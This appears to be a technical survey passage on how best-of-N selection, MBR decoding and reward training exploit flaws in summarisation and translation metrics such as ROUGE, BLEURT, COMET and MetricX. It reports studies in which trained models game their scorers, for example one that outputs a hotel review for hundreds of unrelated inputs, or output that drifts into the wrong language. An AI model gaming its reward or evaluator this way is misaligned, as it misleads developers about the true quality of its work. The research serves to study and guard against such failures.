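*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence. In the paper's example, a generator has two equally likely outputs, so the divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit with the number of candidates. The formula is nearly exact when the generator rarely produces the same output twice. Long, varied summaries probably meet that condition, but translations of a short, easy sentence may not.

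Best-of-N also raises the probability of any given text by at most a factor of N. If a model produces a particular piece of gibberish once in a million outputs, choosing from 2,048 candidates will return it only about 0.2% of the time, even if the metric ranks it first.

### ROUGE against learned scorers on summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used best-of-N to compare ROUGE with learned scorers. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on Reddit users' summaries of their own posts, then had it summarise posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They selected the highest-scoring of up to 2,048 candidates by ROUGE and by each of three reward models, then had people judge the chosen summaries.

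The reward models were language models trained on people's choices between two summaries of the same post. Two of them, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, were the main models in the study. The third was an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter version trained on about 75% as much data. For a post $x$, a preferred summary $y^+$ and a rejected summary $y^-$, training minimised

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}}$$

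where $r$ is the reward model's score. The loss is small when the preferred summary scores much higher.

Selecting by ROUGE improved the summaries less than selecting by any of the reward models. The rate at which people preferred the ROUGE-selected summaries peaked with fewer candidates and at a substantially lower level, then fell much faster. ROUGE requires a reference, so the ROUGE selection presumably used the post's human-written summary. The reward models did better with only the post and the candidate as input.

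Agreement with people on pairs of candidates explains much of the gap. Stiennon and colleagues measured it on summaries from the same 1.3-billion-parameter model:

| Scorer | Agreement with a human labeller |
|---|---|
| ROUGE | 57.7% |
| Amount copied from the post | 58.0% |
| Reward model, 1.3 billion parameters | 65.8% |
| Reward model, 6.7 billion parameters | 70.8% |
| Another labeller | 68.6% |

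Guessing would give about 50%, so ROUGE was only slightly better than chance, and no better than measuring how much of the post a summary copies. ROUGE's agreement fell to about 50% on summaries from a stronger model, which Stiennon and colleagues had trained with human feedback. The reward models still agreed with labellers 62% of the time.

The reward models had faults that selection could exploit. They tended to score longer summaries higher. In one test, Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to summaries from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored the version with the question higher about two times in three. But both models usually penalised a much more serious error, swapping the roles of the people in a summary. The smaller model scored the original higher 93% of the time and the larger one 97%.

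This is a fair test of ROUGE against learned scorers on summaries, because the posts, generator and numbers of candidates were the same and people were the final judges. It doesn't show that BLEURT would have beaten ROUGE. The reward models were trained on judgments of Reddit summaries, many of them written by the same kinds of model that wrote the candidates, and they could compare each summary with its post. BLEURT was trained mostly on ratings of translated news and compares a summary only with a reference. It could lack much of the reward models' advantage for both reasons.

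### How true quality rises and falls

Tracing the whole curve precisely with human judgments would be too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a model instead. They treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as true quality. They used it to label pairs of answers to ordinary written instructions, and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then selected answers with a small model and scored them with the gold one.

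As N grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the curve for best-of-N closely fits

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold score, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted for each reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. At $d=\alpha/\beta$ the gain is back to zero.

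With the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the gain peaks at 1.25 when $d=2.5$, which takes about 1,400 candidates. The answers don't become worse than unselected ones until $d=5$, which would take about 200 billion. With a scorer like this, a developer who goes past the peak with best-of-N wastes computing time and loses some of the gain, but is unlikely to end up worse off than without selection. A scorer with a larger $\beta$ could make the answers worse than unselected ones with far fewer candidates.

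Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it with up to 60,000. They interpret $\alpha$ as reflecting ordinary noise, which makes the gold score rise more slowly than the small model's score. They attribute $\beta$ mostly to text unlike the training data, where the relation between the two scores no longer holds. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and higher peaks. More training data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger generator made little difference to where the peak came.

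The main weakness of this work is its gold standard, which had the same architecture as the models it was used to evaluate. They may have shared faults that comparing them would not reveal, and people might have noticed the drop in quality sooner. BLEURT could also do worse than these reward models, because they were trained on answers from the generator under test, while BLEURT was trained on ratings of other systems' output.

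#### What later work changed

The rise and fall has held up, and later researchers have explained parts of it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much true quality any selection method can gain from a limited number of human comparisons. They modelled the true quality of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and proved that the gain is at most

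$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the allowed divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the probability that a given answer in the dataset is also a possible answer to a new prompt. While $K$ is the smaller term, the limit grows with its square root, like the rising part of Gao and colleagues' curve. Once $K$ passes the other term, increasing it further doesn't raise the limit, because the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are good. The theorem gives an upper limit but doesn't predict how fast quality falls when optimization against a flawed scorer continues past that point.

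Aouad and colleagues tested the data term with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidates. The peak gain grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For their smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, barely more than the 99.0% for $\log M$, while a straight line in $M$ explained only 57.1%. BLEURT-20 was trained on about 430,000 human-rated pairs. If a similar law applied, ten times as many ratings would raise its peak gain by only about 8%.

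Researchers have disagreed about whether best-of-N is a good method. Huang (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that it suffers from reward hacking when N is large, and that even with the ideal N it can fall short of the best possible result. Huang's proposed alternative, which is more cautious about high scores, does not get worse as N grows. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, replied that the second criticism depends on measuring success by average reward. If success is instead measured by how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary one, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal. Both papers find that too large an N does harm. The scorer's numbers keep improving even after N becomes too large, so a developer needs some human judgments to choose N.

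### Choosing without a reference

BLEURT needs a reference, and a system translating a new sentence doesn't have one. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding gets around this by using the candidates as references for each other. From a set $H$ of candidates, it returns

$$\hat{h}=\underset{h\in H}{\arg\max}\ \frac{1}{|H|-1}\sum_{y\in H,\,y\neq h}u(h,y)$$

where $u(h,y)$ is the metric's score for candidate $h$ with $y$ as the reference.

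Suppose a German sentence reports that the council approved the new budget on Monday, and a translation system produces three English candidates that differ only in the verb. The scores below are invented.

| Candidate | Against "approved" | Against "passed" | Against "rejected" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "approved" | – | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| "passed" | 0.90 | – | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| "rejected" | 0.50 | 0.40 | – | 0.45 |

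MBR decoding returns "approved" because it agrees best with the other candidates. ROUGE-1 would give every pair 7/8 and leave a three-way tie, so a metric that treats "passed" as a near-synonym of "approved" is useful here. But if two of the three candidates had contained "rejected", the method would probably have returned the false translation. BLEURT never receives the German sentence, so it cannot detect an error that most candidates share.

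Comparing candidates with one another protects against isolated nonsense. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, generated 1,000 English-to-German candidates per sentence and compared MBR decoding with best-of-N selection by two reference-free versions of COMET. Professional translators rated the results from 0 to 6. Beam search, which looks for the translation to which the system assigns the highest probability, scored 4.47. MBR decoding with BLEURT scored 4.67, while selection by the two reference-free metrics scored 4.05 and 3.44. Some of the translations selected by those metrics had nothing to do with the source. MBR decoding would have ranked an unrelated sentence low because it would match few of the other candidates.

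### Human ratings of translations selected by BLEURT

Freitag and colleagues also ran MBR decoding with several kinds of metric on the same candidates. Professional translators marked errors in the resulting translations, with a major error counting 5 points and most minor ones 1. The two BLEURT versions were prototypes built on RemBERT, the model behind BLEURT-20. YiSi is an embedding-based metric similar to BERTScore.

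| English-to-German translation | BLEU | BLEURT v0.2 | Human error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.030 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.855 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 71.4 | 2.139 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | 71.6 | 2.445 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | 29.2 | 77.1 | 1.571 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.661 |
| A second human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.388 |

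Selecting translations with either version of BLEURT reduced errors significantly compared with beam search, and gave better translations than selecting by word overlap or embeddings. With v0.2, major errors from words that didn't suit the context fell from 151 to 98, and omissions fell from 18 to 7. In German-to-English translation, BLEURT v0.2 gave the lowest error score, 0.272 against 0.345 for beam search, though there was less room for improvement.

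This is strong evidence that BLEURT holds up better under selection than word-matching metrics do in translation. But BLEURT v0.2 still overrated the selected translations, scoring them higher than a professional human translation although their error score was more than four times that of the human translation.

The result depends on good candidates. When Freitag and colleagues used a weaker translation system, with 93 million parameters instead of 375 million, MBR decoding raised BLEURT from 69.7 to 70.5, but the human rating fell from 4.31 to 3.55 out of 6. This is gaming, even though nobody had tried to fool the metric. A weaker system produces more bad candidates and worse substitute references to judge them by.

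Selection may also help very good generators less. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, took 128 candidate translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a large language model, and selected among them with recent learned metrics. They compared the selected translations with those from greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. Human raters generally did not find the selected translations better, and in four cases found them significantly worse, although other learned metrics scored them higher.

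In one Chinese passage, a customer phones to ask whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies that it hasn't but can go out that afternoon. Choosing the candidate with the best MetricX or xCOMET score produced a fluent translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. A rater gave that translation 10 penalty points for accuracy errors, while the greedy translation had only one minor fluency error. MetricX still scored the inaccurate translation as better.

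Kovacs and colleagues suggest that selection used to help mainly with fluency and style. Modern language models already write fluently, so there is less to improve, and selection by a single metric now tends to reduce accuracy. They didn't have people rate the translations selected by BLEURT, but they did measure how closely BLEURT, used as in MBR decoding, followed the human ratings they had. Kendall's tau was 0.11 to 0.27 depending on the language pair, similar to the 0.09 to 0.29 for MetricX, so BLEURT would probably not have selected much better translations. The check is imperfect because it covers only translations that other methods had already selected.

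### When a related metric is the judge

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) named metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* and studied it with Tower-v2, a language model specialised in translation. In their main experiment, the 7-billion-parameter version produced 20 candidate Chinese translations for each English sentence in a 2023 WMT test set, and MBR decoding picked one.

| Selection method | BLEU | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX (lower is better) |
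|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 44.46 | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 |
| MBR with BLEU | 44.34 | 42.99 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 1.43 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.97 | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 1.42 |
| MBR with COMET | 40.21 | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 39.14 | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 |

Selecting translations by BLEURT raised the BLEURT score from 72.89 to 74.33 and lowered the BLEU score from 44.46 to 39.14. The MetricX score improved, and the COMET score fell slightly. A developer can't tell from these numbers alone whether the translations got better.

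The drop in BLEU doesn't prove that the translations got worse. In Freitag and colleagues' experiment, BLEU fell by almost 9 points while translators found fewer errors. Even the human translation scored lower on BLEU than beam search did. BLEU favors the most common wording, which is also the wording to which a translation system assigns the highest probability, whereas BLEURT can give a high score to less usual phrasing. Greedy decoding already tends to produce common wording, so selecting by BLEU changed little in Pombal and colleagues' experiment and didn't even raise BLEU.

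The improvement in MetricX scores doesn't prove a benefit either. BLEURT, COMET and MetricX are all large language models fine-tuned on much the same WMT ratings, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Suppose selection by BLEURT favours sentences that BLEURT overrates by 4 points, and MetricX shares half of that error. MetricX will then overrate the same sentences by 2 points on a comparable scale, so its scores will suggest an improvement even if the translations are no better. BLEURT and COMET scores for individual translations correlate at 0.75, though some of that correlation reflects real quality.

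Pombal and colleagues looked at individual sentences to separate the distortion from real improvement. They first compared greedy translations by the 7-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Tower-v2, where no metric had influenced the output. COMET and chrF changed in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When they compared the smaller model's greedy translations with its COMET-selected ones, agreement fell to about 63%, and for roughly a third of sentences COMET rose while chrF fell. Where chrF didn't change, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average. If COMET hadn't been used to select the translations, a gain of that size would suggest that people prefer the new system about 95% of the time. Selection by BLEURT distorted COMET in the same way, but less strongly.

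Word overlap can be biased against good paraphrases, so Pombal and colleagues repeated the analysis with human scores from WMT's 2024 competition. These scores covered translations selected with COMET but not with BLEURT. COMET again overrated the selected translations compared with the human scores. The Tower-v2 entry, which used COMET for MBR decoding, came first on automatic metrics in all 11 language pairs, but human judges did not rank it first in all of them.

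Switching to another metric didn't solve the problem. Pombal and colleagues measured how well each metric ranked the Tower-v2 entry against its competitors, on a scale where 1 means full agreement with the human rankings and their statistical confidence. COMET scored 0.828 despite the interference, MetricX 0.822 and xCOMET 0.820. chrF, which has no learned errors to share with COMET, managed only 0.596. A word-matching metric is therefore a poor substitute for human judges here, even though the selection did not exploit it. (Pombal and colleagues' own correction, MintAdjust, belongs with the other remedies discussed later.)

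Language models used as judges have the same problem. Pombal and colleagues tested Prometheus 2, a general-purpose judge with 7 billion parameters, and InstructScore, which lists and explains a translation's errors. The test used Chinese-to-English translation. Higher is better in every column.

| Selection method | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 3.54 | -6.07 | 81.58 | 49.80 |
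| MBR with Prometheus 2 | 4.06 | -5.99 | 80.78 | 46.99 |
| MBR with InstructScore | 3.66 | -4.86 | 81.00 | 47.24 |

Each judge gave much higher scores to the translations it had selected, and slightly higher scores to those selected by the other judge. COMET and chrF scores fell in both cases. No human raters scored these translations, so the test can't show whether they were worse. Both judges are far weaker than the language models available in 2026, and a stronger judge may make fewer errors that can be exploited through selection.

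## Training a model to raise its score

Best-of-N leaves the generator unchanged and can make any one text at most N times as likely. Training has no such limit, because each update makes high-scoring text slightly more likely and the next candidates come from the updated model. When translation models were trained to raise their BLEURT scores, the metric failed badly for translation from English into German and Chinese, but not for translation into English.

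### Minimum risk training

Translation models normally learn by maximum likelihood, which raises the probability of each word of a human translation given the source and the preceding words. Metrics play no part in this. *Minimum risk training* (MRT) is a second stage that does use a metric. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, adapted it from older statistical systems to neural ones. For each source sentence $x$ with reference $r$, the model generates a set of candidates $S(x)$, and training minimises

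$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\sum_{(x,r)}\ \sum_{c\in S(x)}Q_\theta(c\mid x)\,\Delta(c,r),\qquad Q_\theta(c\mid x)=\frac{P_\theta(c\mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{c'\in S(x)}P_\theta(c'\mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

The loss $\Delta$ is the negative of the metric's score, so lowering the risk raises the expected score. $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to a candidate. $Q_\theta$ rescales these probabilities to add up to 1 within the set, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the probability goes to the most likely candidates. Nobody can list every possible translation, so Shen and colleagues sampled 100 translations per sentence and added the reference to the set.

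Their paper illustrates this with three candidates that score 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 has an expected score of 0.50. Moving the probabilities to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 raises it to 0.83. Writing $M$ for the metric's score and $\bar M$ for its average under $Q_\theta$, the gradient for one source sentence is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{R}=-\alpha\sum_{c\in S(x)}Q_\theta(c\mid x)\,\bigl(M(c,r)-\bar M\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(c\mid x)$$

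Each update therefore raises the probability of candidates that score above the set's average and lowers the probability of those below it. The metric only has to give each candidate a number, so it can be a word-counting rule or a neural network.

Reinforcement learning does the same job and differs mainly in what it compares each candidate with. One older method compares a randomly sampled output with the output that the model gets by always taking its most probable next word. A newer method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is now common for large language models. It samples a group of outputs for each prompt and gives each output the weight

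$$A_k=\frac{M_k-\text{mean}(M)}{\text{standard deviation}(M)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. GRPO usually adds a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

### ROUGE as a reward for summarisers

In the best-known case of gaming ROUGE through training, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, 2017) trained a summariser on CNN/DailyMail by maximum likelihood, then continued training it with ROUGE-L as the reward. For 100 articles, five crowd workers rated each summary out of 10 without knowing which system had written it.

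| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone raised ROUGE-1 by almost three points, about six times the average improvement that papers on this dataset report. Readability fell by more than a third. Relevance fell too, although ROUGE is supposed to measure whether a summary has the right content. The drop in readability is too large to dismiss as noise in the crowd ratings.

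One of the articles is about the racing driver Jenson Button, who missed the Bahrain Grand Prix because of a mechanical failure. The ROUGE-trained summary scores 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the ordinary one. It starts with an accurate sentence and ends in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." It also describes Button finishing ahead of a rival in the race he never started. A fragment can add matching words, and standard ROUGE ignores the stray full stops. When Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often broke off mid-sentence.

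The last row of the table is for a model trained on a weighted sum of the two losses. The maximum likelihood term keeps the model close to ordinary prose. Its summaries got slightly better ratings than those from maximum likelihood alone, and it kept about half of the ROUGE-1 gain from training on the ROUGE reward alone. ROUGE can therefore be useful as part of a training objective, even though it is a poor objective by itself.

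Later summarisation work kept the mixed loss and changed the reward. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) combined ROUGE with a reward for summaries that follow logically from the reference. The combination beat a ROUGE reward alone, even on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019), summarisers trained on a weighted combination of metrics got significantly better human ratings for relevance, and learned weights worked better than equal ones. Neither paper used BLEURT, which came out in 2020. The experiments below that train a generator on BLEURT all concern translation.

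### BLEURT as a reward for translation into English

In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) asked whether training a model to raise its BLEURT score would improve its translations or teach it to earn high scores with meaningless text. They started with models that translate German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese into English, and trained one copy of each on BLEURT and another on smoothed BLEU, a version of BLEU suited to single sentences.

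They didn't use MRT, because it has to compute the translation model's probabilities for every candidate, which takes a lot of memory when the metric is also a large network. Their *contrastive-margin loss* needs only two of the ten candidates, the one with the highest BLEURT score ($c^+$) and the one with the lowest ($c^-$):

$$\max\bigl(0,\ m-s_\theta(c^+)+s_\theta(c^-)\bigr)$$

$s_\theta$ is the translation model's own score for a candidate, and $m$ is a margin that grows with the gap in BLEURT. The loss reaches zero once the model scores the better candidate higher by at least $m$. Each cell below gives the BLEU score, then the BLEURT score.

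| Source language | Baseline | Trained on smoothed BLEU | Trained on BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 / 0.167 | 30.98 / 0.164 | 28.94 / 0.195 |
| Romanian | 34.11 / 0.069 | 34.47 / 0.071 | 34.17 / 0.077 |
| Russian | 34.20 / 0.086 | 35.11 / 0.094 | 33.07 / 0.155 |
| Japanese | 28.81 / 0.154 | 28.92 / 0.174 | 20.75 / 0.202 |

BLEURT rose in all four language pairs, and Shu and colleagues report relative increases of 11% to 80%. These percentages are misleading because the original BLEURT predicts standardised ratings, so its zero point is arbitrary. The largest gain, for Russian, was about a seventh of the standard deviation of scores for individual translations, which was 0.48. For Japanese, training on smoothed BLEU raised BLEURT about 40% as much as training on BLEURT did, without lowering BLEU.

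The Japanese-to-English model changed the most. Its BLEU fell by eight points, and its translations differed from the baseline's by an average of 12.3 word edits, in a test set where sentences average about 26 words. For German and Russian, the other two pairs that people rated, the difference was between four and five edits.

Shu and colleagues' human evaluation only partly supports their conclusion that training on BLEURT yielded meaningful improvement and did not simply hack the metric. For German, Russian and Japanese, crowd workers compared pairs of translations on adequacy (whether the meaning is right), fluency and coverage (whether anything is missing). The combined results below give the percentage of wins, then losses, for the first system in each row. The rest were ties.

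| Comparison | Adequacy | Fluency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-trained against baseline | 24 / 22 | 21 / 21 | 23 / 17 |
| Smoothed-BLEU-trained against baseline | 26 / 16 | 21 / 17 | 22 / 16 |
| BLEURT-trained against smoothed-BLEU-trained | 27 / 23 | 23 / 23 | 25 / 22 |

Models trained on BLEURT lead the baseline on adequacy by two percentage points, while those trained on smoothed BLEU lead it by ten. Each row has at most 150 comparisons, so BLEURT's lead is about three translations. Even the ten-point lead would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the direct comparison, the BLEURT-trained models come out slightly ahead, but that result is also consistent with no real difference. BLEURT did best on coverage, where it beat the baseline in all three language pairs, but training on smoothed BLEU gave the same combined lead of six points.

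For Japanese, the BLEURT-trained model lost slightly more adequacy comparisons than it won, 29% to 26%, even though its BLEURT score had risen by 0.048. BLEU fell by eight points without a comparable fall in quality. A drop in BLEU was similarly misleading when BLEURT selected translations through MBR decoding.

The paper's other evidence for a real improvement is a sample of 40 translations whose BLEURT scores rose by at least 0.3 while their smoothed BLEU scores fell. Shu and colleagues judged 25 better than the baseline, 10 about equal and 5 worse. The new translation often used a word closer in meaning to the reference's. But the sample contains only translations with large BLEURT gains, and the researchers rated them themselves. They also noticed that rare names could change BLEURT's score a lot, even between two otherwise identical translations.

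Training on BLEURT in these experiments produced no gibberish but little measurable improvement. The human ratings give no reason to prefer BLEURT to smoothed BLEU as a reward.

### A hotel review for every occasion

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran MRT with seven scorers, including BLEU, BERTScore, BARTScore, BLEURT-20 and COMET, in six translation directions. They trained a small model by maximum likelihood, then trained each copy of it on one metric and tracked all the others. The table shows how scores had changed when BLEURT peaked in the runs that trained on it.

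| Direction | Training steps to peak | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 5,750 | +15.0% | -100.0% | -435.0% |
| English to Chinese | 3,500 | +29.0% | -96.8% | -349.4% |
| English to Finnish | 1,400 | +2.2% | -51.2% | -8.0% |
| German to English | 100 | +0.4% | -1.3% | +2.6% |
| Chinese to English | 550 | +1.7% | -7.1% | +12.0% |
| Finnish to English | 250 | +0.3% | -3.7% | +1.0% |

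(COMET scores can be negative, so they can fall by more than 100%.)

On the English-to-German test set of 3,003 sentences, the model gave the same German translation for 689 different inputs. It gave a near-copy, differing by one capital letter, for another 386, so the two made up over a third of the output. The sentence clumsily praises a hotel's location and staff and contains a nonexistent word, "hilfehilfsbereit". BLEURT-20 scores it 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against an English sentence wishing the reader sunshine. A perfect translation would score about 1.

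Yan and colleagues call such a sentence a *universal translation* because it scores well against any reference. They also measured the variety of the model's output by its entropy, which was 6.58 bits, compared with 11.55 for the human translations. At 11.55 bits, practically every sentence is different, while 6.58 bits is the entropy of about 96 sentences used equally often.

This is a clear case of gaming the metric. No human raters judged the output of these runs, but a hotel review is obviously the wrong translation of hundreds of unrelated sentences.

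#### Why this sentence

Yan and colleagues say the translation model produces such sentences easily because the German-English training corpus contains many hotel reviews. They attribute BLEURT's failure to penalise these sentences to its own training data, and suspect that the artificial pairs in that data can amplify biases in the underlying text.

The first part is convincing, because MRT can only reinforce candidates that the model generates, and the model is more likely to generate a frequent type of sentence. This explains how the model found the exploit, but not why BLEURT gives a hotel review a high score when the reference is "123".

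The second part fits the original BLEURT better than BLEURT-20, which is the version in the experiment. BLEURT-20's artificial candidates are either exact copies of the reference or strings of random tokens. A mostly fluent sentence that has nothing to do with the reference resembles neither, and few real translations submitted to WMT are likely to be so wrong. BLEURT-20 may therefore have had very few examples from which to learn that such a sentence deserves a low score. Testing either explanation would require retraining the translator without hotel reviews, or BLEURT with unrelated sentences as bad examples, and Yan and colleagues did neither. (Their remedies instead changed the translator's training objective.)

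#### BARTScore and COMET

BARTScore did even worse than BLEURT. Training on it caused a collapse in five of the six directions, including two of the three into English, where BLEURT held up. From German to English, the model's most frequent output, produced for 141 inputs, was "Mallorca!" repeated over and over. BARTScore rewards text that a language model assigns a high probability, and simple repetition is highly predictable. In a variant of the experiment, Yan and colleagues found suffixes that a model could add to a correct translation without lowering its BARTScore.

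COMET did not collapse in any translation direction. Training the English-to-German model to raise COMET increased its COMET score by 13.4%, its BLEURT score by 1.7% and its score on UniTE, another learned metric, by about 10%, but lowered its BLEU score by 14.8%. COMET, like BLEURT, is trained on human ratings, so such training does not by itself make a metric collapse.

Unlike BLEURT, COMET compares the candidate with the source as well as the reference. This difference may not explain COMET's resistance, because a version of UniTE without access to the source did not collapse either. COMET and UniTE are both built on the language model XLM-RoBERTa, which could partly explain why neither collapsed. The shared model also weakens the evidence that COMET's gains were real, because the two metrics may share faults. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a fault common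 to all the metrics.

### Why the two BLEURT studies differ

The two experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | 2021 experiment | 2023 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| BLEURT version | BLEURT-Base, English only, 12 layers | BLEURT-20, multilingual, 32 layers |
| Direction | Into English | Into and out of English |
| Loss | Highest against lowest of 10 candidates | MRT over 12 candidates |
| Chosen stopping point | Highest BLEURT on validation data | Highest BLEURT, after 100 to 5,750 steps |
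| Human ratings | Yes | No |

Translation direction is the best-supported explanation, because Yan and colleagues varied it while keeping the metric and the loss the same. All three of their runs into English ended with slightly higher BLEURT, slightly higher COMET and somewhat lower BLEU. Shu and colleagues found similar results for German and Russian, so the two studies hardly conflict where they overlap. It is unclear why direction matters. BLEURT-20 may have learned from more or better ratings of English text, or it may have weaknesses in the other languages that the same training exploits more easily.

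The version of BLEURT could also matter, but the original English model can't score German output, so the experiments can't separate the effect of version from that of translation direction outside English. The effect of the loss is also uncertain, because neither team tested both losses on the same metric. The contrastive margin might slow the search for an exploit, since it moves only two candidates at a time and stops once the gap between them is wide enough.

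The stopping point matters because the collapse was not immediate. Early in the English-to-German run, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE all improved while BLEU and BERTScore fell. If Yan and colleagues had stopped there, their results would have looked much like the earlier study's. Both teams saved the version of the model with the highest BLEURT score. This is reasonable as long as BLEURT tracks quality, but it selects the collapsed version once the model has learned a universal translation. The score peaked within 550 steps in the runs translating into English, so training produced no exploit in those runs. A longer run or a different search might still produce one.

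### Why BLEU barely moved

When Yan and colleagues trained on BLEU, it did not rise from English to German or Chinese, and it rose by less than 1% in the other four translation directions. The other metrics hardly changed. In the 2021 study, training on smoothed BLEU raised BLEU by 0.1 to 0.9 points. These small gains might make BLEU look far more resistant to gaming than BLEURT.

Much of this is because Yan and colleagues had already used BLEU to choose the best version of the model from the maximum-likelihood stage, which left less to gain. Their 12 candidates also came from beam search, which tends to return near-copies of one sentence. Shu and colleagues point out that such candidates often have identical BLEU scores. If every candidate scores the same, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. A reward can therefore look robust simply because the model can't learn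 how to raise it.

Training can raise BLEU a lot when the starting system is weaker. In the original MRT study, training on smoothed BLEU raised the BLEU score of a Chinese-to-English system by up to 7.2 points. Two evaluators compared 100 translations from before and after training, and preferred the new one about 54% of the time and the old one about 23%. This suggests that the gain was at least partly real, but the conditions favoured it because the candidate set always included the human reference, which has a perfect score and is also a good translation.

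BLEU and ROUGE have one protection that BLEURT lacks. A candidate scores well only if it shares words with the reference, so no sentence can score well against both "123" and a news report. A model that games these metrics has to predict words that the reference is likely to contain, which keeps its output loosely tied to the source. The ROUGE-trained summaries lost their grammar and some of their facts but were still recognisably about the right article, whereas the hotel review had no connection to its source.

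### Larger models and newer metrics

The translation models in both BLEURT studies are tiny by current standards. In *MO-GRPO* (2025), Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues used BLEURT as a GRPO reward for language models with about 3 billion parameters. Training a Japanese model, Sarashina, on BLEURT alone raised its BLEURT score for English-to-Japanese translation from 0.66 to 0.70. They did not evaluate that run with human raters or other metrics, so it is unclear whether the translations improved.

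Their main experiments combined BLEURT with a formula that rates how easy a text is to read. Plain GRPO adds the two rewards, so the one that varies more between candidates dominates, and here that was readability. Llama 3.2, another of the models, learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually Japanese altogether. In one example it answered with a simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability and still got 0.57 from BLEURT. A proper Japanese translation of the same text got 0.69 from BLEURT.

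The pattern was the same in Chinese. The share of Llama's outputs that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7%, yet average BLEURT fell only from 0.69 to 0.62. A GPT-4o mini judge preferred the trained model's output to the original model's in just a third of cases. The readability score caused this failure. BLEURT was meant to keep the translations accurate, but text in the wrong language lowered its score so slightly that it did little to prevent the failure.

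The paper's proposed method, which standardises the rewards separately before adding them, cut the share of non-Chinese output to 5.6%. Heavily penalising non-Chinese output cut it to 1.2%, even with plain GRPO.

#### MetricX and WALAR

MetricX, one of BLEURT's successors at Google, has a similar weakness. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve translation for languages with few human translations to learn from, so they used MetricX-24 to score translations from the source text alone, without reference translations. When they trained LLaMAX3, an 8-billion-parameter translation model, on this score, the share of output in the wrong language rose from about 8% to 92%.

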